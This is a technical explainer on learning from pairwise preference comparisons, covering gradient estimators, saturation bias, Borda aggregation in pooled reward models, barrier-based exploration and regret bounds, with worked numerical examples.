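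For the person with weights $(3,1)$ for accuracy and brevity, suppose $w=(0.5,0.5)$ and $\delta=0.1$. If the learner draws $U=(0.6,0.8)$, it compares $(0.56,0.58)$ with $(0.44,0.42)$. The utility difference is 0.52, so the first option wins 62.7% of the time. The estimate is $(12,16)$ if the first option wins and $(-12,-16)$ if it loses, and neither is close to $(3,1)$. Their probability-weighted average is $(3.05,\,4.07)$. For the perpendicular direction $(0.8,-0.6)$, the same calculation gives $(2.85,\,-2.14)$. The mean over these two directions is $(2.95,\,0.97)$, which is close to $(3,1)$.

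### The exact mean

Lu and colleagues replace the approximation with an exact formula, which they call a comparison identity. It rests on a fact from calculus. If $h$ is a smooth function on the unit ball, $U$ is a random point on the ball's surface and $V$ a random point inside it, then

$$d\,\mathbb E_U[h(U)\,U]=\mathbb E_V[\nabla h(V)].$$

In one dimension the surface consists of the points $-1$ and $+1$, and the formula reduces to the fundamental theorem of calculus: half of $h(1)-h(-1)$ is the average slope of $h$ between them. Lu and colleagues let $h$ be the mean of the bit, seen as a function of the direction. They work with convex losses. For a linear utility, their identity becomes

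$$\mathbb E[\hat g]=c_t\,\theta_t,\qquad c_t=4\,\mathbb E_V\big[\sigma'(2\delta\langle\theta_t,V\rangle)\big]$$

under the Bradley-Terry model. The slope $\sigma'$ is never more than 0.25, so $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1. On average, then, the estimate points exactly along $\theta_t$ however large $\delta$ is, and the flattening of the logistic curve only makes it shorter. In the example $c_t$ is 0.976.

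If the utility is curved, its gradient varies from point to point and the flattening can also tilt the estimate. For this general case, Lu and colleagues bound the length of the bias by

$$\frac{2d}{d+1}\cdot\frac{MG^2}{\gamma}\,\delta,$$

where $G$ is the largest possible gradient and $M$ limits the curvature of the bit's mean (about 0.19 for Bradley-Terry). In the example the bound is 0.51, while the actual bias is about 0.08. Because the logistic link is symmetric, it has no curvature at zero. Lu and colleagues use this to obtain a second bound that shrinks with $\delta^2$, and it gives 0.16 here.

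The order of the steps in the proof matters in high dimensions. The more obvious order, approximating the link by a straight line first and then multiplying the error by $d/(2\gamma\delta)$, gives a bound $(d+1)/2$ times as large. For 4,096 features, that is a factor of about 2,000.

### How far apart should the two options be?

A smaller $\delta$ brings the two options closer together and reduces the bias, but it also makes the estimate noisier. Every single estimate has length $d/(2\gamma\delta)$, whatever $\theta_t$ is. For the person with weights $(3,1)$:

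| Distance $\delta$ | Length of each estimate | Mean estimate | Comparisons for a random error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | (1.96, 0.65) | 120 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (2.93, 0.98) | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 200 | (3.00, 1.00) | 400,000 |

If $\theta_t$ keeps changing, the learner can't average many estimates of the same $\theta$, although the last column assumes it can. Instead, it takes a small step after each comparison and relies on the random errors to cancel over many steps. For ordinary gradient descent, the part of the regret bound due to noise grows like $(d/\delta)\sqrt T$. The part due to bias, and to keeping $w$ far enough from the edge of the decision set to leave room for both options, grows like $\delta T$. Ignoring constants and $d$, the two parts are equal at $\delta=T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 rounds and 0.03 for a million.

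With a linear utility, this compromise is more cautious than necessary. The average utility of $w^+$ and $w^-$ equals the utility of $w$, so showing a spread of options does not by itself lower the average utility. But a linear utility has its maximum at the edge, so a learner that must stay a distance $\delta$ from the edge in every direction loses some utility in every round. Lu and colleagues therefore also study a version that draws its options from an ellipsoid, which becomes thin in the directions where $w$ is near the edge and stays wide in the others. The estimate then includes the inverse of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, and this inverse grows without limit as the ellipsoid flattens. The inverse cancels in the comparison identity, so the bias stays small.

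### Passing the estimate to an ordinary learner

Nothing in the estimate depends on what the learner does with it. Lu and colleagues exploit this in a wrapper that they call Duel-To-First-Order. "First-order" describes learners that use gradients. The inner learner proposes $w_t$, the wrapper runs the comparison around it, and the learner then updates as if the utility in that round had been $\langle\hat g_t,w\rangle$. Let $u_t$ be any sequence of benchmark options fixed in advance, and let $v_t$ be the point closest to $u_t$ that leaves room for both comparisons. Over any stretch $I$ of consecutive rounds, the true regret against the $u_t$ is at most

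$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\in I}\langle\hat g_t,\,v_t-w_t\rangle\Big]+C\delta|I|,\qquad C=G(D+1)+\frac{2d}{d+1}\cdot\frac{MG^2D}{\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the decision set. The first term is the inner learner's regret on the made-up utilities, and the second covers bias, smoothing and the distance from the edge. It can be large in practice. With $G=1$, $D=2$ and $d=10$, $C$ is about 4.4, so at $\delta=0.1$ the bound allows 0.44 of extra regret per round.

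The theorem requires the inner learner's guarantee to hold for every sequence of estimates it might receive, since each $\hat g_t$ depends on a random direction and an unpredictable choice. Algorithms built for adversarial problems already have such guarantees, so the wrapper uses the worst-case analysis twice, once for the changes in $\theta_t$ and once for the noise in $\hat g_t$. The theorem also allows the benchmark to differ from round to round, so it covers static regret, dynamic regret and regret over shorter intervals.

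The wrapper also requires the value of $\gamma$. Using the wrong value matters little if the true one is constant, since the error multiplies all estimates by the same factor, which is like changing the step size. If the true value varies between people, more decisive people again have more influence.

### Saturation changes the weight of each round

When $\theta$ is fixed and $\delta$ is constant, the shortening factor $c_t$ is the same in every round and harmless. When $\theta_t$ changes, $c_t$ changes too, and the learner's steps add up, on average, to $\sum_t c_t\theta_t$, while the best fixed option depends on $\sum_t\theta_t$. Strong preferences have a smaller $c_t$, so they get too little weight, as in the tone example, and the sum of the estimates can point the wrong way even if each estimate points the right way on average.

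One dimension is enough to produce the error. Let $\theta_t$ be $+4$ in one round and $-1$ in three. The total is $+1$, so the best fixed option is $x=+1$. A learner at $w=0$ can compare the extremes, $+1$ and $-1$, or a close pair, $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. The mean bit in favour of the positive option is $\tanh(\delta\theta_t)$:

| | Round with $\theta=+4$ | Each round with $\theta=-1$ | Sum over four rounds |
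|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing $+1$ with $-1$ | 0.999 | −0.762 | −1.29 |
| Comparing $+0.1$ with $-0.1$ | 0.380 | −0.100 | +0.08 |

When the learner compares the extremes, the sum has the wrong sign and the learner moves towards $-1$. The strong preference is four times the size of a weak one, but the bit cannot exceed 1, so the strong round counts only 1.3 times as much as a weak one. With the close pair, it counts 3.8 times as much, and the sum has the right sign. The sign changes at $\delta\approx0.27$.

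The close comparison gives the right answer, but it takes many more rounds to do so. Suppose the four kinds of round arrive in random order. The wide comparison leans towards $-1$ by 0.32 per round, which is two standard errors from zero after about 35 rounds. The close comparison leans towards $+1$ by only 0.02 per round, so it needs almost 10,000 rounds to be two standard errors from zero. A designer who chose $\delta$ to get clear results would therefore choose the wide comparison, which gives the wrong answer.

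### The same error in a pooled reward model

Ordinary RLHF faces a version of this problem whenever it pools comparisons from annotators who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda scores, or how often each option beats a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility.

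The reason is visible in the gradient of the log-likelihood. Suppose that every option has its own score $\hat u$, that all pairs are equally common and that data are unlimited. At the best fit the gradient is zero, so for each option $a$ the model's predicted wins match the actual ones:

$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma(\hat u_a-\hat u_b)=\sum_{b\ne a}P(a\succ b).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $a$, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side rises with $\hat u_a$, so a higher Borda score always means a higher fitted utility. In the one-dimensional example, $+1$ beats $-1$ only 34% of the time, so a pooled model with a single weight, fitted to that pair, would estimate the weight as $-0.33$. Fitted to the close pair, it would estimate $+0.20$, while the true average weight is $+0.25$.

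*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also shows that the ranking can change with a small shift in how often each answer is sampled for comparison. In one example, half of the annotators assign utilities of 6, 1 and 4 to three answers, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. The trained model favours the second answer over the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but favours the first if the third makes up 4%. More data would not correct this.

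When all three answers are equally common, the fit again wrongly ranks the first highest, but doubling the noise in people's choices puts the second ahead. This happens because doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every utility difference, which moves the comparisons to a straighter part of the curve.

The evidence for language models is suggestive. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. These results fit the theory, but they do not show that Borda aggregation is the cause, because any single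 score for two conflicting criteria would be a compromise between them. A synthetic experiment in the same paper is a cleaner test because the true utilities were known. The learned scores in that experiment closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility.

How much average utility can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and let people choose with probability $\sigma(\beta(u-u'))$, so that a larger $\beta$ means more decisive choices. They compare the best achievable average utility with what a method achieves on the least favourable population. If each person supplies one comparison, the ratio is at least

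$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

for every method, even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5 for $\beta=10$. It approaches 1, meaning no unavoidable loss, as $\beta$ goes to zero and all the comparisons move to the straight part of the curve.

### When no algorithm can succeed

*Dueling Convex Optimization* contains a stronger negative result. Its feedback model differs from Bradley-Terry in one respect. Saha and colleagues assume that the better option wins with probability $\tfrac12+\nu$, where $\nu$ is the same for every pair and every round. A person is then as likely to notice a tiny difference as an enormous one. Their proof describes two possible worlds with the same two options, here in terms of losses, so lower is better:

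| | Loss in 99% of rounds | Loss in 1% of rounds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, option 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| World 1, option 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| World 2, option 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| World 2, option 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |

Option 1 is better in the first world and option 2 in the second. With error-free choices ($\nu=\tfrac12$), option 2 wins 99% of comparisons in both. The learner receives identical data, so no algorithm can find the better option in both worlds. An algorithm also can't keep static regret low in both, because it would show each option as often in one world as in the other.

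The gap in the first world is only 0.0001 because of the numbers chosen. If the usual loss of option 1 were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gap would be 0.009 and the data would be the same.

Under this feedback, a learner can recover the direction of each $\theta_t$ but not its length, and moving the options closer together doesn't change this. In the example with $\theta=+4$ once and $-1$ three times, the positive option has a mean bit of $2\nu$ in the first round and $-2\nu$ in each of the others, so the sum is $-4\nu$ at every distance. The best compromise depends on the lengths, but if the function never changes, following the direction downhill is enough, and the algorithms in the paper do this.

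The impossibility theorem does not apply to the Bradley-Terry link because the mean bit passes through zero with a finite, positive slope. Near zero, the mean bit is approximately proportional to the utility difference, so a preference four times as strong makes it almost four times as large. The adversarial guarantees and the impossibility theorem are therefore both correct, and they make different assumptions about near-ties.

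*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) covers a family of link functions for which the mean bit near zero behaves like the utility difference raised to a power $p$, with its sign kept. The estimated gradient then has the right direction, but its length is proportional to the true length raised to the power $p$. At $p=1$, which includes Bradley-Terry, this is the ordinary gradient, and at $p=0$ only the direction remains. At $p=3$ the curve is flat at zero and strong preferences count for too much. If $\theta$ is $+4$ once and $-1$ five times, the values sum to $-1$, but their cubes sum to $+59$, which has the wrong sign. The paper's guarantees are for a fixed function, where an estimate of the wrong length slows learning but still points in the right direction.

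Noise therefore carries the information about preference strength, and removing it can hurt the learner. Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* trains a policy without knowing the link. At each step, it compares the current policy with a slightly altered one many times and keeps only the majority verdict. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on the wrong link while the goal stays fixed, but it can fail if preferences stay the same during each vote and change between votes. In the example, four reliable votes would then give $+1$ once and $-1$ three times, which is the same feedback as in the impossibility theorem.

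### If close comparisons are unavailable

To avoid the impossibility result, the learner needs close options to compare. Bradley-Terry choices between two distant options can be as ambiguous as those in the impossibility proof. For example, if $\theta$ were $-0.33$ in every round, $+1$ would lose to $-1$ as often as it does in the mixture of $+4$ and $-1$, although the best option is different. Comparing $+0.1$ with $-0.1$ would distinguish the two cases, but a learner restricted to $+1$ and $-1$ could not tell them apart. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, anonymous comparisons of a fixed set of answers do not determine average utility.

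The method also requires people to respond to small differences as the model assumes. Someone shown two nearly identical answers may not notice that one is slightly better, and choose at random. The link is then flat around zero, so $\gamma$ is zero and the estimator gets no information about which way to move. This is a weakness because the method relies on the comparisons people are likely to find hardest.

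How long a person takes to choose may supply the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The evidence drifts faster when the utility difference is larger, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. If one ignores the timing, the model's choice probabilities are those of Bradley-Terry. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. Multiplying the choice bit by this weight gives a quantity whose mean is exactly the utility difference, even when that difference is large.

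In the paper's simulations, the error of a pooled Bradley-Terry fit stopped falling at a level set by the disagreement between people, while the new estimator's error kept shrinking. The gain on real data was small. The data were choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. On a measure of how closely the estimated weights matched the average person's, where 1 is a perfect match, the new method scored about 0.998 from 5,000 choices and the pooled fit about 0.994.

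The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, an assumption that would fail if some annotators were more careful than others. Its analysis also covers only people drawn independently from a fixed population, not an adversarial sequence. But if the threshold is known, the weighted bit is an unbiased estimate of each utility difference separately, so it would stay unbiased however $\theta_t$ changed.

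## What regret is achievable when the linear utility changes arbitrarily?

The estimator above turns each comparison into a noisy guess at $\theta_t$. Regret then depends on how the learner uses these guesses and on how much room it has to place two options around its current setting. This room is smallest at the edge of the decision set, where a linear utility has its maximum.

### Following the leader slowly

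Suppose for now that the learner sees $\theta_t$ itself after each round. An adversary can still defeat follow the leader, the strategy of picking the option with the highest total utility so far. In the tone example, where options run from $-1$ to $+1$, let $\theta_t$ be $+0.5$ in round one and then alternate between $-1$ and $+1$. After round one the total is $+0.5$, so the learner picks $+1$ and loses 1 in round two. The total is now $-0.5$, so the learner switches to $-1$ just as $\theta_t$ returns to $+1$. This pattern repeats, so over 10,000 rounds the learner loses almost 10,000, while a neutral tone loses nothing.

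Follow-the-regularised-leader adds a convex penalty $R$, the regulariser, which stops the choice from swinging:

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\max_{w\in\mathcal D}\Big\{\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle\theta_s,w\rangle-R(w)\Big\}.$$

With $R(w)=w^2/2$ and a step size of $\eta=0.01$, the learner's choice is the running total times 0.01. It alternates between $+0.005$ and $-0.005$ and loses about 50 in total. For $R(w)=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ in any number of dimensions, the regret against a fixed option $u$ is at most

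$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the learner slow to reach $u$, and a large one makes it overreact. If all the vectors have length at most 1, setting $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ gives regret of at most $\sqrt T$.

Online mirror descent makes a similar update one round at a time. It maps the current option through the gradient of $R$, takes the step there, and maps the result back:

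$$\nabla R(\tilde w_{t+1})=\nabla R(w_t)+\eta\,\theta_t.$$

If $\tilde w_{t+1}$ falls outside the decision set, the learner moves to the closest option inside it, measured by the Bregman divergence $R(w)-R(\tilde w)-\langle\nabla R(\tilde w),w-\tilde w\rangle$. This is the gap at $w$ between $R$ and its tangent at $\tilde w$. With $R(w)=\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, the method is ordinary gradient descent.

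Mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader make the same choices when no step leaves the feasible set. They differ when a step does leave it, because mirror descent discards part of the history when it moves back to the set. This is why gradient descent, a form of mirror descent, adapted within 100 rounds when readers switched from a chatty to a formal tone, while follow-the-regularised-leader never adapted.

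### Exploring near the edge

A learner that gets feedback only on the options it shows must replace $\theta_t$ in these updates with an estimate, and the regret bound then depends on the estimate's squared length. If the learner explores equally far in every direction, it can go no further than the nearest edge of the set of options. When the learner is close to that edge, the options it shows are close together, which makes the estimates very large.

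In *Competing in the Dark* (2008), Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin found a way round this for value feedback, where the learner shows one option and sees its utility as a number. They explain that unbiased estimates must be large near the edge if exploration is centred on the current option, so they chose a regulariser that makes large estimates harmless.

Their regulariser is a self-concordant barrier, a type of function from the theory of interior-point optimisation. It is smooth and convex, rises to infinity at the edge of $\mathcal D$, and satisfies two conditions at every interior point and in every direction $h$:

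$$|D^3R[h,h,h]|\le 2\big(D^2R[h,h]\big)^{3/2},\qquad |DR[h]|\le\sqrt{\vartheta}\,\big(D^2R[h,h]\big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $D^kR$ is the $k$-th derivative along $h$. The conditions prevent the curvature from changing abruptly and use $\vartheta$ to limit the slope relative to the curvature. For a ball of radius 1, $R(w)=-\ln(1-\lVert w\rVert^2)$ is a barrier with $\vartheta=1$. Every convex set in $d$ dimensions has a barrier with $\vartheta=d$, as *Best-of-Three-Worlds Linear Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Adaptive Regret Bounds* (2023) notes, but computing it efficiently is not always possible.

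The curvature of the barrier at $w$ defines a region around $w$ called the Dikin ellipsoid:

$$\big\{y:\ \langle y-w,\ \nabla^2R(w)(y-w)\rangle\le1\big\}.$$

The ellipsoid always lies inside the decision set. On the interval from $-1$ to $+1$, it extends 0.71 in each direction when centered at $w=0$, just under 0.1 at $w=0.9$, and just under 0.01 at $w=0.99$. With more features, its shape depends on how much room there is in each direction. If accuracy and brevity each run from 0 to 1 and the learner is at $(0.5,\,0.95)$, the ellipsoid given by the standard logarithmic barrier extends 0.35 along the accuracy axis and 0.05 along the brevity axis. A circle would need a radius of at most 0.05 to stay inside the set, which would make the estimate of the accuracy weight about seven times as noisy.

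The algorithm of Abernethy and colleagues, written here for utilities, works as follows:

1. The learner starts at the minimum of $R$, a natural centre of the decision set.
2. In round $t$, it computes the eigenvectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of $\nabla^2R(w_t)$. The eigenvectors are the axes of the Dikin ellipsoid, and axis $i$ extends $\lambda_i^{-1/2}$ from the centre.
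3. It picks an axis $i$ and a sign $\varepsilon=\pm1$ uniformly at random.
4. It shows the option $y_t=w_t+\varepsilon\lambda_i^{-1/2}e_i$ and observes the utility $\langle\theta_t,y_t\rangle$.
5. It forms the estimate $\hat g_t=d\,\langle\theta_t,y_t\rangle\,\varepsilon\,\lambda_i^{1/2}e_i$, whose mean is exactly $\theta_t$.
6. It applies follow-the-regularised-leader to all the estimates so far, with the barrier as $R$, to obtain $w_{t+1}$.

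Near the edge, $\lambda_i$ and $\hat g_t$ can both be huge. But the barrier also curves sharply there, so a large estimate moves the learner only a short distance. The proof therefore uses the local norm, $\langle g,\nabla^2R(w)^{-1}g\rangle^{1/2}$, to measure estimates, because $\lambda_i$ cancels in it. If utilities lie between $-1$ and $1$, every estimate has local norm at most $d$, even near the edge.

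The remaining difficulty is that $R$ is infinite on the edge, where the best fixed option lies. The proof uses a benchmark slightly inside instead. If it moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the centre, a growth bound listed in *Optimal Rates for Bandit Nonstochastic Control* (2023) limits the rise of the barrier to $\vartheta\log(1/\alpha)$. On the interval, for example, $R$ is only 3.9 at 0.99 and 6.2 at 0.999. Apart from the small cost of moving the benchmark, regret is then at most about

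$$\frac{\vartheta\log(1/\alpha)}{\eta}+2\eta d^2T.$$

With $\alpha=1/\sqrt T$ and a suitable $\eta$, both terms are of order $d\sqrt{\vartheta T\log T}$. The bound in Abernethy and colleagues' theorem has a leading constant of 16. For $d=10$ on a ball, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 70,000 rounds.

An earlier algorithm had also achieved regret of order $\sqrt T$, but it was too slow to use. The new algorithm was efficient enough for problems such as choosing a route through a network when the learner sees only the total travel time. In 2012, *Towards Minimax Policies for Online Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* still described it as the only successful use of mirror descent when the learner observes a single value per round.

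The barrier keeps every choice inside the set, so the learner never discards history. In the tone example, with 6,000 chatty rounds followed by 4,000 formal ones, a learner that used this barrier with a step size of 0.02 and saw each $\theta_t$ would still choose $+0.975$ at the end.

### Balancing noise against bias

Lu and colleagues obtain several rates for comparison feedback, depending on how the learner explores and how the utility curves. With spherical exploration and gradient descent, their bound is

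$$\frac{3Dd}{4\gamma\delta}\sqrt T+C\delta T,$$

where $\delta$ is the exploration distance, $D$ the diameter of the decision set, and $\gamma$ the slope of the bit's mean at zero. The constant $C$ is the one from their wrapper theorem. The terms are equal when $\delta$ is proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, and regret is then of order $T^{3/4}$. The same run has adaptive regret of order $T^{3/4}$ on every stretch of rounds. A related algorithm competes with a moving benchmark, at a rate that depends on how far the benchmark moves.

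To improve on $T^{3/4}$, Lu and colleagues use a barrier to shape their ellipsoidal exploration. The learner shows $w_t\pm\delta A_tU$, where $U$ is a random direction and $A_t=\nabla^2R(w_t)^{-1/2}$ stretches the sphere into a scaled-down Dikin ellipsoid. If the utility is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate $L$, the average utility of the two options differs from the utility at the centre by only order $\delta^2$. The bias due to the link is also of order $\delta^2$. Regret is then at most

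$$\frac{\vartheta\log(1/\alpha)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta d^2T}{2\gamma^2\delta^2}+C'D^2\delta^2T+\alpha GDT,\qquad C'=L+\frac{2M_3G^3D}{\gamma},$$

where $G$ is the largest possible gradient and $M_3$ bounds the third derivative of the bit's mean. Setting $\alpha=1/(T+1)$ makes the last term negligible. The best $\eta$ reduces the two terms that contain it to order $d\sqrt{\vartheta T\log T}/\delta$. Ignoring everything but $T$, the learner must now balance $\sqrt T/\delta$ against $\delta^2T$. This gives $\delta=T^{-1/6}$ and regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

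A utility that also curves downward by at least $\sigma>0$ in every direction is strongly concave. For such utilities, Lu and colleagues add $\eta\sigma t$ to the barrier's curvature, which shrinks the ellipsoid over time so that its squared width in round $t$ is at most $1/(\eta\sigma t)$. The sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$, so the total bias stays small even with a fixed $\delta$, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Strong concavity still helps without smoothness, where balancing $\log T/\delta^2$ against $\delta T$ in spherical exploration gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms.

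A linear utility is perfectly smooth ($L=0$) but has no curvature, so the $T^{2/3}$ regret bound applies but the $\sqrt T$ bound, which requires curvature, does not. Adding artificial curvature does not seem to help. Subtracting a penalty $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ from each utility would give regret of roughly $\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ on the penalised utilities, but the penalty could distort the total by about $\sigma T$. These two terms are equal at $\sigma=T^{-1/3}$, which gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$ again.

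### Is the rate for linear utilities $T^{2/3}$ or $\sqrt T$?

The abstract of *Dueling in the Dark*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop poster, gives a regret rate of $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for linear utilities with a sigmoid link. Lu and colleagues, who do not cite the poster, obtain the weaker rate of $T^{2/3}$ for what appears to be the same problem.

The remaining obstacle in Lu and colleagues' analysis is the nonlinearity of the link function. With $L=0$, the constant $C'$ reduces to $2M_3G^3D/\gamma$, which equals $G^3D$ under the Bradley-Terry model. If win probabilities were linear in utility differences, $M_3$ and $C'$ would be zero, and the bound would fall to $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The bias from this nonlinearity is real, because saturation can lead a learner with a fixed $\delta$ to the wrong compromise.

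Lu and colleagues count the regret of both options the learner shows, but this does not explain the gap, because when utility is linear, counting only the regret of their centre would give the same result. The choice of adversary is also unlikely to explain it. Lu and colleagues assume an oblivious adversary, and an adaptive one would only make $\sqrt T$ regret harder to achieve.

The definition of regret could account for the difference. If regret counted lost win probability instead of lost utility, saturation would not be an error, because the bits measure wins. When $\theta_t$ changes, the two definitions can favour opposite options, as with $\theta=+4$ once and $-1$ three times. The abstract of *Dueling in the Dark* refers to gradients of "the underlying utility functions", which suggests regret in utility, but it does not define regret.

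The estimators may also differ. A short calculation suggests that a learner can avoid most of the bias. In one dimension, comparing $w+\delta$ with $w-\delta$ gives a mean bit of $\tanh(\delta\theta)$, which falls short of $\delta\theta$ by about $(\delta\theta)^3/3$. Doubling the distance doubles the useful part but multiplies the shortfall by eight. The combination

$$\frac{8\tanh(\delta\theta)-\tanh(2\delta\theta)}{6\delta}$$

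therefore cancels the shortfall and equals $\theta$ up to an error of order $\delta^4$. One comparison per round is enough to estimate it. The learner uses distance $\delta$ with probability $8/9$ and $2\delta$ otherwise, reverses the bit when it used $2\delta$, and multiplies the result by $1.5/\delta$.

If $\theta$ is $+4$ in one round and $-1$ in three others, the true sum is 1. At $\delta=0.1$, the ordinary estimates sum to 0.81 on average, and the combined estimates sum to 0.96. The combined estimates are only 1.5 times as long as the ordinary ones. Balancing $\sqrt T/\delta$ against $\delta^4T$ gives regret of order $T^{3/5}$, which is better than $T^{2/3}$, and using more distances would bring the exponent closer to $1/2$.

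This is a sketch, and it relies on the logistic link being smooth and symmetric. It suggests that $T^{2/3}$ reflects one estimator's bias and that comparisons contain enough information to do better, which makes the 2024 rate plausible. But the abstract neither explains how its estimator handles saturation nor proves the $\sqrt T$ rate. Since Lu and colleagues prove their $T^{2/3}$ in full, the two sources don't settle whether $\sqrt T$ is achievable.

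### What no learner can beat

An adversary can choose the same $\theta$ in every round, so lower bounds for fixed preferences also apply when preferences may change. Bengs and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for features in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of smaller order on that set.

Even a learner that sees each $\theta_t$ in full incurs some regret. Suppose that in each round the adversary puts all the weight on one feature, with a random sign, and gives each feature $T/d$ rounds. The learner's average utility is zero because it cannot predict the signs. The best choice in hindsight is the corner of the cube that matches each feature's majority sign, which gains about $0.8\sqrt{T/d}$ per feature. The regret is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{dT}$, or about 250 for $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$. On the cube, then, seeing only one comparison per round instead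 of all of $\theta_t$ raises the best possible regret by a factor of at least order $\sqrt d$.

*Self-Concordant Perturbations for Linear Bandits* (Lévy, Valeau and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the worst-case lower bound is also of order $d\sqrt T$ for learners that see numerical utilities instead of comparisons. Known algorithms match this bound on the cube. On a ball, an algorithm that sees exact utilities can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$. The lower bound for comparisons applies to the cube, so it does not settle whether a learner that sees only comparisons can achieve the same rate on a ball.

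A one-bit comparison can be about as useful as a numerical utility value, because the value mostly reflects how good the current setting $w_t$ is, which doesn't show which way to move. A comparison cancels this part. In the local norm, the estimate from one comparison has length $d/\delta$ under the Bradley-Terry model, while the value-based estimate has length at most $d$. For a fixed $\delta$, using comparisons therefore increases the noise by only a constant factor, and bias is the main obstacle to $\sqrt T$ regret.

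For general convex losses, the known gap is wider. Lu and colleagues point out that efficient methods achieve $\sqrt T$ regret from values, up to logarithmic factors, while their own bound from comparisons is $T^{3/4}$. They give no lower bound showing that this gap is unavoidable.

The original barrier method is not optimal in $d$, even with value feedback. Its regret on general convex sets is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log T}$, because the Dikin ellipsoid can be much smaller than the set. At the centre of the cube, the ellipsoid extends only 0.71 in each direction, while the corners are $\sqrt d$ away. *The entropic barrier* (2014) describes a sampling scheme that uses more of the set. Lévy and colleagues instead add heavy-tailed noise to the running total of estimates and choose the option that is best under the noisy total. On the cube, that option is a corner. For $d=10$, their bound on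 average regret over the cube is 0.35 after 10,000 rounds and 0.043 after a million. Abernethy and colleagues' bound is still 1.88 after a million rounds, close to the largest possible value of 2.

With comparisons, such wide exploration would have the further drawback of increasing saturation.

### Several comparisons in each round

A system could ask for $B$ comparisons before it updates. In *Dueling in the Dark*, Saha and colleagues state that regret then falls to order

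$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\min\{B,d\}}}\sqrt T.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound for $d=10$ and 10,000 rounds is 1,000 with one comparison per round, 447 with five, and 316 with ten or more.

Averaging $B$ independent estimates improves the regret because it divides the random part of the mean squared length by $B$. One estimate has mean squared length of order $d^2$. With $B=d$, the average has mean squared length of order $d$, the same as if the learner had seen the exact utilities of two nearby options. The regret is then $\sqrt{dT}$. On the cube, even a learner that sees $\theta_t$ cannot avoid this regret, so larger batches cannot improve the rate. On a ball, gradient descent with full knowledge of $\theta_t$ achieves $\sqrt T$, so larger batches might still help.

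All $B$ comparisons must share the same $\theta_t$. This assumption is reasonable if one person answers ten questions in a sitting, but less so if ten people with different tastes answer one each.

Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences*, found a similar limit for a fixed convex function when a person picks the better option with a constant error rate. Asking for $m$ comparisons in parallel reduces the number of rounds by a factor of $\min\{m,d\}$, and they proved that this dependence on $m$ is optimal. If the person instead picks the best of $m$ options, the reduction is only of order $\min\{\log m,d\}$, so eight options give about as much information as three separate comparisons. Their algorithm uses only the direction of each estimate, so it would not be safe when preferences of different strengths alternate.

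### The rates in numbers

The table ignores constants and logarithms. The columns for $d=10$ include the dependence on the number of features, for a ball of radius 1.

| Setting | Growth in $T$ | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds, $d=10$ | 1,000,000 rounds, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical exploration (Lu and colleagues) | $T^{3/4}$ | 1,000 | 31,600 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
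| Ellipsoidal exploration, smooth utility (Lu and colleagues) | $T^{2/3}$ | 460 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 46,000 |
| Ellipsoidal exploration, smooth and strongly concave utility (Lu and colleagues) | $\sqrt T$ | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Linear utility, one comparison per round (*Dueling in the Dark*) | $\sqrt T$ | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Linear utility, ten comparisons per round (*Dueling in the Dark*) | $\sqrt T$ | 100 | 1,000 | 320 | 3,200 |

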